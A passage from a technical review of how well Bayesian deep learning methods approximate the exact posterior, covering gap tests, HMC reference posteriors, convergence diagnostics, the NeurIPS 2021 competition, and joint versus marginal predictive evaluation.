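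They tested this on a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1, using 10 to 10,000 observations. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the data increased, and the estimated noise approached 1. The learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's thesis, proves that in linear regression the best dropout rate goes to zero as the amount of data grows without limit, so the approximate posterior collapses to a single point, as it should.

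The one-weight example shows what this reply does not settle. Every observation is y = 1 at x = 1, and dropout sets the slope to zero at some rate. The table gives the standard deviation of the slope. Both dropout columns use a regulariser that weakens correctly with n, and the last column also uses the rate that minimises the objective in *Deep Insights*.

| Observations | Exact posterior | Dropout, rate fixed at 0.1 | Dropout, tuned rate |
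|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.240 | 0.299 |
| 10 | 0.156 | 0.293 | 0.00006 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.299 | effectively 0 |

The uncertainty rises slightly with a fixed rate, so weakening the regulariser isn't enough to make it shrink. Tuning the rate does make it shrink, but far too fast. The example is extreme because dropout can represent uncertainty about a single weight only by setting it to zero, a value that ten observations make very implausible. Still, a method can pass a test of whether uncertainty shrinks and be badly wrong about how much. Osband and colleagues make the related objection that the tuned method has no guaranteed rate of convergence and no guaranteed limit on its error relative to exact inference.

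Tuning can also fail in practice. In one experiment in *Deep Insights*, a dropout rate of 0.5 gave a better ELBO than no dropout but a worse test log-likelihood. One suggested explanation is that the rate is part of the model rather than the approximation. Le Folgoc, Martinez Manzanera and colleagues (2021) likewise argue that dropout changes the Bayesian model. If so, dropout's distance from the original network's posterior reflects both a change of model and an error in inference.

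### Gaps cut into real datasets

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier paper by Foong and others, extended the gap test to the UCI regression datasets, a standard collection of small real problems. According to *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022), the tester holds out the examples in the middle region of one input feature, then repeats this for each feature. A good method should predict well on ordinary random splits and avoid very low log-likelihoods on the gap splits.

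In *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, Ober and Rasmussen (2019) used these splits to test the neural linear model, a compromise between exact and approximate inference. The model treats the last hidden layer of a network as fixed features and does exact Bayesian linear regression on them. Ober and Rasmussen compared several ways to learn the features, using networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 units.

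A network trained conventionally, with the Bayesian layer added afterwards, failed catastrophically in the gaps of some datasets, particularly "energy" and "naval". Choosing features by the probability the model gives to the training data, with a penalty on large weights, did even worse. A version that also put a prior on the noise variance avoided catastrophic failure, and its carefully tuned two-layer form had by far the best results. All these versions are exact in the last layer, so exactness there doesn't guarantee sensible uncertainty if the features are poor. Mean-field variational inference and dropout performed reasonably on the ordinary splits without tuning, but had their known problems in the gaps.

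The gap splits have no exact posterior to compare with, so a bad score can come from either the model or the inference. A good score is also ambiguous. In the 2019 paper that introduced the splits, a single conventionally trained network was competitive with Bayesian methods on the "power", "protein" and "wine" datasets. Simple interpolation may be enough on those datasets, as it was in the first gap problem of Yao and colleagues.

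Foong and colleagues compared methods with the infinite-width process on the "naval" dataset, so they could attribute the failure to the inference. The dataset has 14 inputs but varies mostly along one direction, so many points lie between others. Each method started with five labelled points and added 50 more, always choosing the one with the highest predictive variance. The infinite-width process with one hidden layer reached a test error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when the points were chosen at random. With mean-field variational inference, choosing points by variance raised the error from 0.15 with random points to 0.94, about as bad as always predicting the average. It selected no points from the clusters nearest the centre of the data.

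### Simulated classes with known probabilities

In *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems*, Ries, Michalenko and colleagues (2022) simulated two classes from a known distribution so they could check whether 90 per cent intervals for the class probability contained the true value. They generated 100 datasets and fitted every method to each, using networks with two layers of 10 units.

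| Method | Coverage (target 0.90) | Interval width | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Bootstrap | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Variational inference | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The deep ensemble had the same calibration error as MCMC, but its intervals excluded the true probability more than half the time. Coverage, unlike calibration error, depends on the spread around the averaged prediction. Ries and colleagues explain that the ensemble's 100 networks differ only in their random starts, so their spread reflects the training procedure rather than the limited data. The bootstrap, which trains each network on a random resample of the data, had much better coverage with the same amount of computation. Variational inference had the widest intervals,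 but they still often excluded the true probability, so they must often have been in the wrong place.

This test concerns inputs like the training data. In *Calibrated and uncertain*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) also looked at inputs far from that data. Their inputs were points in a plane, and the true class probability depended only on the distance r from the centre. They tested a neural ensemble, a variant with a modified loss, dropout sampling, evidential deep learning (a single network that outputs its own uncertainty), a Gaussian process, and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models how densely each class fills the plane. They measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the class probability.

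All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where training data were plentiful. As training data increased, average uncertainty on the test set rose for evidential deep learning and fell or stayed constant for the other five. The methods differed most at distances of 80 and beyond, where there were essentially no training data. In that region, the four neural methods, which used ReLU units, gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 with almost no uncertainty, while the Gaussian process gave about 0.5 with high uncertainty. The mixture was also uncertain, but its probabilities drifted away from 0.5 as the training data increased, probably because of numerical errors.

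So good calibration near the data didn't imply uncertainty where evidence was lacking. But the networks' confidence there was not necessarily wrong when judged against the true process. In one of the two main datasets, the log odds in favour of the more widely spread class are r/4 − ln 8, which gives odds of about 60 million to one at r = 80. A ReLU network's log odds also become a straight line far out in any direction, so its extrapolation has the right form. Grefsrud and colleagues found that the networks almost matched the true probabilities in the thinly populated outer part of this dataset. The networks were right because the true log odds happened to have the form they extrapolate, and their reported uncertainty would not have warned a user if this had not been the case.

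Another dataset removed this advantage by giving both classes the same distribution, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the predictions of the two ensembles and dropout sampling varied greatly with the training settings and the direction. Evidential deep learning could give the correct 0.5, but with almost no uncertainty. The mixture returned exactly its prior, 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.29. Even the Gaussian process failed this time, because its fitted prior variance approached zero as data accumulated, which left it with almost no uncertainty anywhere.

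Grefsrud and colleagues also explain why calibration and a return to the prior can conflict. If s of n observations at an input belong to class A, a symmetric prior of strength α gives A a probability of (s + α)/(n + 2α). With α = 0, this is the observed frequency, which is unbiased, but a single observation of class A makes the model certain of A. With α = 1, the probability is 2/3 after that observation and 1/2 with no observations. The prior keeps the model cautious when there are no data, but once there are data it biases the probability toward 1/2, though this bias disappears as n grows.

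### From small problems to large models

A method can pass all these tests without approximating any network's posterior. For example, a rule could add variance in proportion to the distance from the nearest training point and reduce it where points are dense. This rule would look right on the Gaussian-process example but could be badly wrong on photographs, because shifting an image by a few pixels moves it far in pixel space without changing its content.

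The references also cover little of the range of modern networks. Foong and colleagues ran HMC only for one and two hidden layers because they couldn't ensure convergence for deeper networks, where they relied on the infinite-width process alone. They caution that gaps are most relevant to problems with few input variables. With many variables, the region between the training points can occupy very little of the space, so a network may handle gaps well and still be overconfident on most unfamiliar inputs. Each test also examines one prediction at a time, so it doesn't check the relationships between predictions.

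Failures may carry over to larger models more often than successes do, but the evidence is limited. Ries and colleagues expect that methods that do poorly on simple problems will do no better on complex ones. They saw similarly large disagreements between methods on a simulated aerial image with more than 1.5 million test pixels. The share of pixels that a method classified with high confidence ranged from 27 per cent for variational inference to 81 per cent for MCMC, but the researchers could not tell which method was right without known probabilities. Grefsrud and colleagues decline to generalise beyond their three datasets, and recommend that scientists build toy data with the same mathematical properties as the data they work with.

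## How close do practical methods come to the exact posterior on real networks?

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to compute a reference posterior for a small image classifier. Among sampling methods that need less computation than HMC, the best gave probabilities that differed from the reference's by about 0.10 in total variation, averaged over test images. A deep ensemble differed by about 0.12 and a single trained network by 0.19. Separate HMC runs differed from each other by 0.074, so the reference only approximates the exact posterior.

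### Computing the reference posterior

Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posteriors of two main networks. One was ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers and roughly 270,000 weights, which they fitted to CIFAR-10. The other was a recurrent network, which processes text in sequence. It classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

The researchers adapted the ResNet so that it would have a well-defined posterior that HMC could sample. Batch normalisation, a standard component of such networks, rescales the signals from each image using the other images in the same batch, so the probability of one label depends on other examples. They replaced it with a version that treats each image separately. They also swapped the ReLU units for smooth ones, which raised HMC's acceptance rate. They left out data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly cropped or flipped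 copies of images, because it would make the posterior density change at random from one calculation to the next. The results therefore don't directly cover image classifiers that rely on batch normalisation and augmentation.

To draw a sample, HMC gives every weight a random momentum and then moves the weights in many small "leapfrog" steps, along the path that a frictionless particle would take. Each step needs the gradient for all the training data, which costs about as much as one epoch (one pass through the data) of ordinary training. The path must be long enough to make the new sample nearly independent of the old one. If the posterior for a weight were a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation α, a weight starting at w₀ with momentum m would move as

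w(t) = w₀ cos(t/α) + αm sin(t/α)

At t = πα/2, the w₀ term is zero and the weight equals αm, a fresh draw from the Gaussian. Izmailov and colleagues used this path length, setting α to the prior's standard deviation. They confirmed that the posterior standard deviation of most weights was close to the prior's.

For CIFAR-10, the prior variance was 1/5, so the prior standard deviation α was 0.447 and the path length was 0.702. With a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 steps. The text classifier had a prior variance of 1/40 and needed 24,836 steps per sample. Larger steps would need less computation but follow the path less accurately. On CIFAR-10, making the steps five times as large reduced the average acceptance probability from 72 to 46 per cent.

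Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains (separate sampling runs from different random starts) on each dataset. For CIFAR-10, they discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240. Each sample took about an hour on 512 processors, and the whole run needed as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The 50-network deep ensemble they compared with HMC needed 25,000 epochs.

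### Did the chains converge?

No test can prove that a particular HMC run was long enough to converge. The standard diagnostic, R̂ ("R-hat"), checks whether chains with different starts give the same answer. It applies to any quantity that can be calculated from a sample, such as the probability of "cat" for one test image. With M chains of N samples each, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the M chain averages. Izmailov and colleagues use the formulas

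σ² = (N − 1)W/N + V

R̂ = (M + 1)σ²/(MW) − (N − 1)/(MN)

R̂ is close to 1 if the chain averages are nearly equal, and large if each chain is stuck in its own region, because V is then large. For three chains of 240 samples, R̂ reaches 1.1 when the standard deviation of the chain averages is 0.28 times the standard deviation within a chain. So if a predicted probability has a standard deviation of 0.3 within each chain, the chain averages can still have a standard deviation of 0.08 when R̂ is 1.1.

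About 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on IMDB had an R̂ below 1.1. R̂ was also low for most weights, but it was very high for some, which means that the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains scored only slightly better than one long chain. We would expect this if a single chain can reach most of the different kinds of prediction, so it is further evidence that the predictions converged.

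When Izmailov and colleagues compared one chain's averaged predictions on CIFAR-10 with those of the other two chains combined, the most probable class still differed for 6 per cent of the test images. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reports that the released chains agreed on 90 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test set, but on less than 60 per cent of some other datasets.

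The small number of samples could have caused this disagreement. To test this, the 2022 paper simulated new chains by resampling the first one, and these agreed on more than 94 per cent of inputs in every dataset. If the samples within a chain are roughly independent, then their number can't explain the disagreement. If they aren't, each chain contains less information than its length suggests and was too short. Either way, the reference is less reliable on some kinds of input than on the ordinary test images.

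### Chains can agree and still be wrong

Suppose one solution basin has 90 per cent of the posterior probability, and its networks give an image a 0.5 probability of showing a cat. Another basin has the remaining 10 per cent, and its networks give 0.9. The exact posterior predictive probability is 0.54. If all three chains start in the smaller basin and never leave it, they all give 0.9 and R̂ is about 1, but the prediction is off by 0.36.

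The forum post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* raises this kind of objection to the HMC study, arguing that good mixing of the predictions doesn't show that the chains spend the right share of their time in each basin. Its author suspects that the chains jump between basins and spend too much time in small ones, where the networks generalise poorly.

The general point is correct, but the suggested mechanism is doubtful. If an HMC chain moves freely between basins, the accept-or-reject rule ensures that it visits them in proportion to their probability in the long run. The proportions are more likely to be wrong if the chains rarely move between basins, as in the example.

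The post also cites the poor mixing of some weights. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because chains in equivalent copies of the same basin have different weights but make the same predictions. The post also assumes that HMC generalises worse than ordinary training, but Izmailov and colleagues found this only on corrupted images. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, HMC was 89.6 per cent accurate, compared with 83.4 per cent for a single trained network.

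None of this shows that the proportions are right. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that most of the posterior probability could in theory lie in regions that a sampler never reaches.

### Simulation-based calibration

A tester can check a sampler without any reference posterior by generating data from the model itself. This procedure is called simulation-based calibration:

1. Draw a setting of the weights, w*, from the prior.
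2. Generate a dataset D from the network with those weights, including the noise.
3. Run the sampler on D to get L independent posterior samples.
4. Choose a quantity, such as the function's value at one input, and count how many of the L samples give a lower value than w* does.

The tester repeats these steps many times with new draws of w*. If the sampler is exact, every count from 0 to L is equally likely. By Bayes' rule, p(w) p(D | w) = p(D) p(w | D), so given D, w* is a draw from the exact posterior, like the L samples, and its rank among them is random. If the sampler's distributions are too narrow, w* is too often above or below nearly all the samples, and if they are too wide, it is too often near the middle.

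Suppose a sampler for the first section's one-weight example gets the posterior mean right but gives half the correct standard deviation. Its 90 per cent intervals would miss the true slope 41 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. The same check can be used on a deep ensemble of five networks. If the networks were samples from the exact posterior, the true function value would be below all five of their predictions in one sixth of the simulations.

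The test can miss a broken sampler if the tester ranks the wrong quantity. A sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior would pass the test for the function's value, because w* is also a draw from the prior. It would fail if the tester ranked the likelihood p(D | w) instead, because w* generated the data and usually fits them much better than other draws from the prior do.

Computing time is the main obstacle to running the test on large networks. At an hour per sample, one CIFAR-10 chain of 290 samples takes about 12 days on the 512 processors, so 100 repetitions would take more than three years. For the text classifier, at 105 seconds per sample, 100 repetitions would take about two months. The test is much more practical for approximations that need little compute. But even a sampler that passes it on simulated data may fail on real photographs, because labels generated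 by random networks can produce a posterior with a very different shape.

Izmailov and colleagues did one simulation of this kind on a small regression problem. They drew a network with three hidden layers from the prior, generated 120 noisy observations from it, and ran two HMC chains with the same prior and noise level. The chains gave almost identical predictions, and the true function stayed within three standard deviations of the predicted mean. This is encouraging, but one draw isn't enough to tell whether the ranks are evenly distributed.

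### Distances from the reference

Izmailov and colleagues used two measures to compare each method's predictions with HMC's. Agreement is the share of test inputs for which the method and HMC have the same most probable class. It doesn't measure how close their probabilities are, so the researchers also computed the total variation distance between the two predictive distributions, averaged over the test inputs.

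The comparison included four versions of stochastic-gradient MCMC. Langevin dynamics is the simplest, and stochastic-gradient HMC adds momentum. The two "cyclical" versions repeatedly start with large steps to reach new regions, then shrink the steps. One of them also uses a preconditioner to adjust the step size for each weight. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. In the HMC row, agreement and total variation compare one chain with the other two combined.

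| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.38% | 91.98% | 0.109 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical with preconditioner | 87.46% | 90.96% | 0.111 |
| Deep ensemble (50 networks) | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 |
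| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 |

Ranking the methods by accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by total variation distance from HMC, except that the deep ensemble is a percentage point more accurate than the preconditioned sampler but slightly further from HMC. Methods with the same accuracy can still differ considerably in their predictions. The cyclical sampler without a preconditioner is as accurate as HMC, but the two choose different classes for 7 per cent of the images.

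The paper describes deep ensembles as closer to HMC in total variation than Langevin dynamics and plain stochastic-gradient HMC, but in its reported results the ensembles are slightly further away. It also calls mean-field variational inference the worst approximation in a caption, although the single network is worse on every measure.

These small differences could disappear or reverse if the methods were compared with a more accurate reference. If HMC's predictions differ from the exact ones by an average total variation of r, each method's true distance can be up to r larger or smaller than its measured distance. The deep ensemble and Langevin dynamics could therefore swap ranks if r were above 0.0025. We don't know r, but one HMC chain differs from the other two by 0.074, so at least one side of that comparison must be 0.037 or more from the exact answer. The gap of 0.091 between the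 best sampler and the single network is much less likely to reverse, because r would have to be above 0.045.

An average over all test images can also understate the errors on difficult ones. If the deep ensemble matched HMC exactly on the easier half of the images, its average total variation distance from HMC on the other half would be 0.23. On corrupted versions of the test images, all the distances were nearly twice as large, including the distance between HMC chains.

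In this study, calibration was a poor guide to how closely a method matched HMC. Deep ensembles and mean-field variational inference had the best-calibrated predictions, but HMC was underconfident, and Langevin dynamics and the preconditioned sampler matched its confidence levels more closely.

### When the most accurate methods are not the closest

Comparisons with the same HMC samples give very different results when the competing methods are trained differently. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) compared more methods with these samples, including ensembles whose members are each an approximate posterior. One method was IVON, a form of variational inference that also assumes independent weights but uses estimates of the loss's curvature during training. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10.

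| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 90.3% | 0.069 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 94.0% | 0.099 | 0.258 | 0.107 |
| Ensemble of IVON models | 88.1% | 0.077 | 0.388 | 0.107 |
| Ensemble of dropout models | 94.1% | 0.031 | 0.186 | 0.116 |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.130 |
| Dropout sampling | 92.7% | 0.008 | 0.216 | 0.132 |
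| Ensemble of Laplace approximations | 94.5% | 0.012 | 0.174 | 0.142 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 0.010 | 0.174 | 0.144 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 89.8% | 0.046 | 0.387 | 0.161 |
| Single network | 92.5% | 0.045 | 0.296 | 0.172 |

The deep ensemble is much more accurate than the ensemble of IVON models and has a lower calibration error and less than half the log loss, but its predictions are further from HMC's. A user who wanted predictions close to HMC's would therefore pick the wrong one of the two by comparing log loss or calibration error. The ensemble of SWAG models is as close to HMC as the ensemble of IVON models and far more accurate.

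Some of the distance probably comes from differences in training rather than in inference. The deep ensemble is about 6 points more accurate here than in the 2021 study. Seligmann and colleagues list a data-augmentation factor among the settings for IVON, while HMC used no augmentation. They also reduced the weight of the KL term in mean-field variational inference to a fifth, so its target posterior wasn't exactly the same as HMC's. A method that is 4 points more accurate than HMC must also disagree with it on at least 4 per cent of the images.

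Seligmann and colleagues conclude that fidelity depends most on approximating the posterior well around each peak. Single SWAG and dropout models were closer to HMC than the deep ensemble, even though the ensemble covers several peaks. Ensembles of SWAG or dropout models were closer still. They also acknowledge the criticism that the HMC samples may not represent the posterior faithfully because the chains disagree.

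### The NeurIPS 2021 competition

A 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ranked entries by how closely their predictions matched HMC's. The final ranking for the "light" track used only CIFAR-10, although the organisers had originally planned to use retinal photographs. The extended track also included medical images and small regression problems with gaps in the training data. Entrants had to use a specified network for each task, such as a version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, for CIFAR-10.

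The organisers hid the test labels, and the NeurIPS guide *Getting Started* (2021) told entrants to submit only predictions. These were class probabilities for images and, for regression, 1,000 draws from the predictive distribution for each test input. Entrants could use data augmentation, but according to the competition's FAQ page, *Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning*, the HMC sampler they had to match did not use it.

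The scores were agreement and total variation for images, and the Wasserstein-2 distance for regression. To calculate this distance between two equally large sets of one-dimensional draws, the tester can sort both sets, pair the values in order, and take the root-mean-square of the differences. If one set is the other shifted by 0.1, the distance is 0.1.

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) gives the scores of the three best entries. MedMNIST is the collection of medical images.

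| Method | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 total variation | MedMNIST agreement | MedMNIST total variation | Regression distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ensemble of IVON models | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| 2. Ensemble of SWAG models | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| 3. Sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |

The IVON ensemble won both tracks, although the SWAG ensemble was marginally closer to HMC on the medical images. The sequential anchored ensemble, a variant of the deep ensemble, came third overall but was closer to HMC than the SWAG ensemble by total variation on CIFAR-10 and on the regression problems. A later rerun with a simplified IVON gave similar results on the images and reduced the regression distance to 0.075.

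Even the winner chose a different class from HMC for more than a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images. Its total variation, 0.198, is about twice that of the best sampler on the ResNet, but the two were tested on different networks, so this doesn't show that the sampler is a better method.

The competition drew hundreds of submissions. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the organisers' account, concludes from the winning entries that covering several peaks of the posterior is important. The results support this, but the two best entries also modelled each peak well, so the two effects can't be separated. Seligmann and colleagues add that competition entries are usually so heavily tuned for their tasks that they are weak evidence of a method's general quality.

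IVON's results can depend heavily on its settings. In the 2024 paper, an ensemble of IVON models with a ResNet-20 had an accuracy of 94.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and a log loss of 0.179, compared with 88.1 per cent and 0.388 in Seligmann and colleagues' study. The fidelity measured for one version of IVON therefore may not hold for another. The 2024 paper also trained a network with 25.6 million parameters on ImageNet, but evaluated it by benchmark scores rather than fidelity.

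### Cheaper and newer samplers

More recent work has tried to reduce the computation needed for a reference posterior. In *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025) first fit the whole network with variational inference. They find that many of the weights contribute little to the uncertainty of the predictions, and use this to speed up full-batch HMC. Their method works on networks with tens to hundreds of thousands of parameters, about the size of the ResNet-20. But it relies on variational inference to identify the important weights, and variational inference can badly underestimate uncertainty, as earlier sections showed. A tester should therefore compare the result with ordinary HMC on a smaller network before using it as a reference.

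Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also takes more computation on ReLU networks than on networks with smooth units. Its leapfrog steps rely on the gradient changing smoothly, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (2024) addresses this difficulty, which Izmailov and colleagues avoided by using smooth units. A reference for a network with smooth units is not an exact reference for the ReLU version, because the two networks have different posteriors.

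*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (2024) compares HMC with methods that need less computation: variational inference, a Laplace approximation for the last layer, dropout sampling and deep ensembles. *Neural-Inspired Posterior Approximation (NIPA)* (2026) proposes combining slow, accurate sampling with two faster components, one that learns patterns in the parameter space and one that reuses earlier samples.

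Adding noise during training can also turn deep ensembles into proper samplers. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) introduces a software package for this and other Bayesian methods. The paper shows that stochastic-gradient MCMC reduces to gradient descent when the temperature, which controls the amount of random noise in each step, goes to zero. Training each ensemble member with suitable noise therefore produces parallel chains that converge to the posterior. Convergence is guaranteed only in the long run, so a user would still need a reference or simulated data to find out how close a run of practical length has come.

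## Is it enough to check one prediction at a time?

Checking one prediction at a time is enough if each decision depends on a single outcome and the model will not learn from later outcomes. Otherwise, two models can agree on every individual prediction and still lead to very different decisions. The comparisons with HMC in the previous section could not detect such differences, because they measured the distance between predictions for one test image at a time.

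*The Neural Testbed* illustrates the problem with two coins. One is fair. The other always lands the same way, but nobody knows which way, and heads and tails are equally plausible. The probability of heads on a single flip is 0.5 for either coin, but the predictions for two flips differ:

| Result of two flips | Fair coin | Coin that always lands the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
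| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A marginal prediction concerns one outcome, while a joint prediction gives a probability to each combination of several outcomes. Suppose a model treats the second coin's flips as independent. Its marginal predictions are exactly right, but over two flips the KL divergence from the correct joint prediction to the model's is ln(0.5/0.25) = ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Each further flip adds 0.693 nats, for a total of 6.2 over ten flips.

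The mistake matters for someone who wants as many heads as possible in 100 flips and can choose the coin each time. The best plan is to flip the second coin first, keep using it if it lands heads, and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. This gives 74.75 heads on average. Someone who believes all the flips are independent has no reason to prefer either coin or to switch coins after the first result, and sticking with one coin gives 50 heads on average.

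### How a model makes joint predictions

A network with a single setting of its weights predicts several labels by multiplying its marginal predictions, so it treats the labels as independent. A posterior gives a joint prediction by multiplying first and averaging afterwards:

q(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, w) p(w | D) dw

An ensemble does the same by averaging over its members. In the first section, one ensemble had members that gave "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other had two members that both gave 0.5. For two labels of the same input, the first ensemble gives "yes, yes" a probability of (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, and the second gives it 0.25. A joint score can therefore distinguish two ensembles that get identical marginal scores.

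Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022) explain in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning* that, by the chain rule of probability, the log loss of a joint prediction is the sum of the losses from predicting the labels one after another, with the model updated on each label before it predicts the next. After one "yes", the first ensemble's probability of a second "yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, while the second ensemble's stays at 0.5.

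Joint predictions can matter even if the model never updates. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends two films to a new user and wants the user to enjoy at least one. Users are of two equally common types. Film A pleases nearly everyone of the first type and almost nobody of the second, and film B does the reverse, so each pleases about half of users overall. Film C pleases 73 per cent of the first type and 50 per cent of the second, and film D does the reverse, so each pleases about 62 per cent overall. If the service picks the two films with the highest individual probabilities, it recommends C and D, and about 13 per cent of users enjoy neither. Recommending A and B would satisfy almost everyone.

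Wen and colleagues also prove a bound for decisions whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on n outcomes. Choosing the best action according to an approximate joint prediction of those outcomes, rather than the exact posterior predictive, lowers expected reward by at most √(2 KL), where KL is the average divergence from the exact posterior predictive to the approximation. For example, a divergence of 0.02 nats lowers expected reward by at most 0.2. Accurate marginal predictions do not guarantee such a bound when the reward depends on several outcomes.

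### A benchmark that rewards fidelity

The Neural Testbed scores methods on marginal and joint predictions with data from a known process:

1. Draw a network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and random weights.
2. Draw between 1 and 1,000 training inputs from a two-dimensional Gaussian, and let the network generate a yes-or-no label for each.
3. Train the method on these examples.
4. Draw one or ten new inputs, generate their labels, and take the log ratio of the probabilities that the generating network and the method give to those labels.

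The tester repeats this for many test batches, generating networks, training-set sizes and noise levels, and the loss is the average log ratio.

The exact posterior predictive minimises this loss, although nobody ever computes it. Let p* be the generating network's probability for the test labels, p̄ the exact posterior predictive's and q the method's. Then

E[ln (p*/q)] = E[ln (p*/p̄)] + E[ln (p̄/q)]

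The first term on the right is the mutual information between the test labels and the generating network, given the training data, and it doesn't depend on the method. Given the training data, the generating network is a draw from the exact posterior, as in simulation-based calibration, so the test labels follow p̄. The second term is therefore the average of KL(p̄ ‖ q), which has its minimum, zero, only when q equals p̄. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) use this split in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*.

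A model that treats two flips of the second coin as independent has a loss of ln 4 = 1.386 nats. Half of this is unavoidable, because nobody can know beforehand which way the coin will land. The other half, 0.693 nats, comes from the wrong joint prediction.

An approximation can't beat the exact posterior here on average, though it can on an ordinary benchmark. The tester still doesn't know the first term, so they can't tell from the loss how far the best method is from the exact posterior predictive. But that term cancels when we subtract one method's loss from another's, leaving the difference between their average KL divergences from the exact posterior predictive, plus sampling error.

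### Similar marginal scores, different joint scores

*The Neural Testbed* reports these averages for seven methods:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Loss, one prediction | Loss, ten predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout sampling | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
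| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A hypermodel is a function that turns random numbers into the weights of a network, so each draw gives a different network.

The methods score almost the same in the first three columns. On the joint loss for ten predictions, the deep ensemble, dropout sampling and mean-field variational inference do about as well as a single network, while the last three methods do much better. The ensemble with prior functions has the lowest accuracy and the highest calibration error of all seven methods, but the second-best joint loss.

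Stochastic-gradient MCMC is 1.367 − 0.947 = 0.42 nats closer to the exact joint prediction than the single network is. Only about 0.07 nats of this comes from its better marginal predictions (ten times the 0.007-nat difference on one prediction). Most of the rest comes from modelling how the labels depend on each other. Stochastic-gradient MCMC also needed orders of magnitude more computation than the competing methods.

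### What prior functions add

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed random prior functions in their 2018 paper on reinforcement learning. Each ensemble member is the sum of two networks. One has random weights that never change, and training adjusts the other so that the sum fits the data. The members agree near the training data, because the trainable network compensates for the fixed one there, but their predictions differ elsewhere, where there are no data to fit.

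In the first section's one-weight example, a version of this method reproduces the exact posterior. For each member, draw a fixed slope s from the prior, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Also add noise with the correct variance, 0.25, to the observed y = 1, which gives a target t. Then train an additional slope g to minimise

(t − s − g)²/0.25 + g²

The solution is g = 0.8(t − s), so the member's total slope is s + g = 0.8t + 0.2s. Across members, the total slope has mean 0.8 and variance 0.64 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.2, the same as the exact posterior. Without the fixed slope and the added noise, every member would have a slope of 0.8, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty about the slope.

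In the Testbed's plots, the members of an ordinary neural network ensemble have similar but not identical boundaries between the classes, while the members of an ensemble with prior functions have very different ones. The two ensembles' average predictions are mostly alike, so marginal scores don't distinguish them. Their joint scores differ mainly for small training sets, and the gap widens as the number of simultaneous predictions grows from one to ten.

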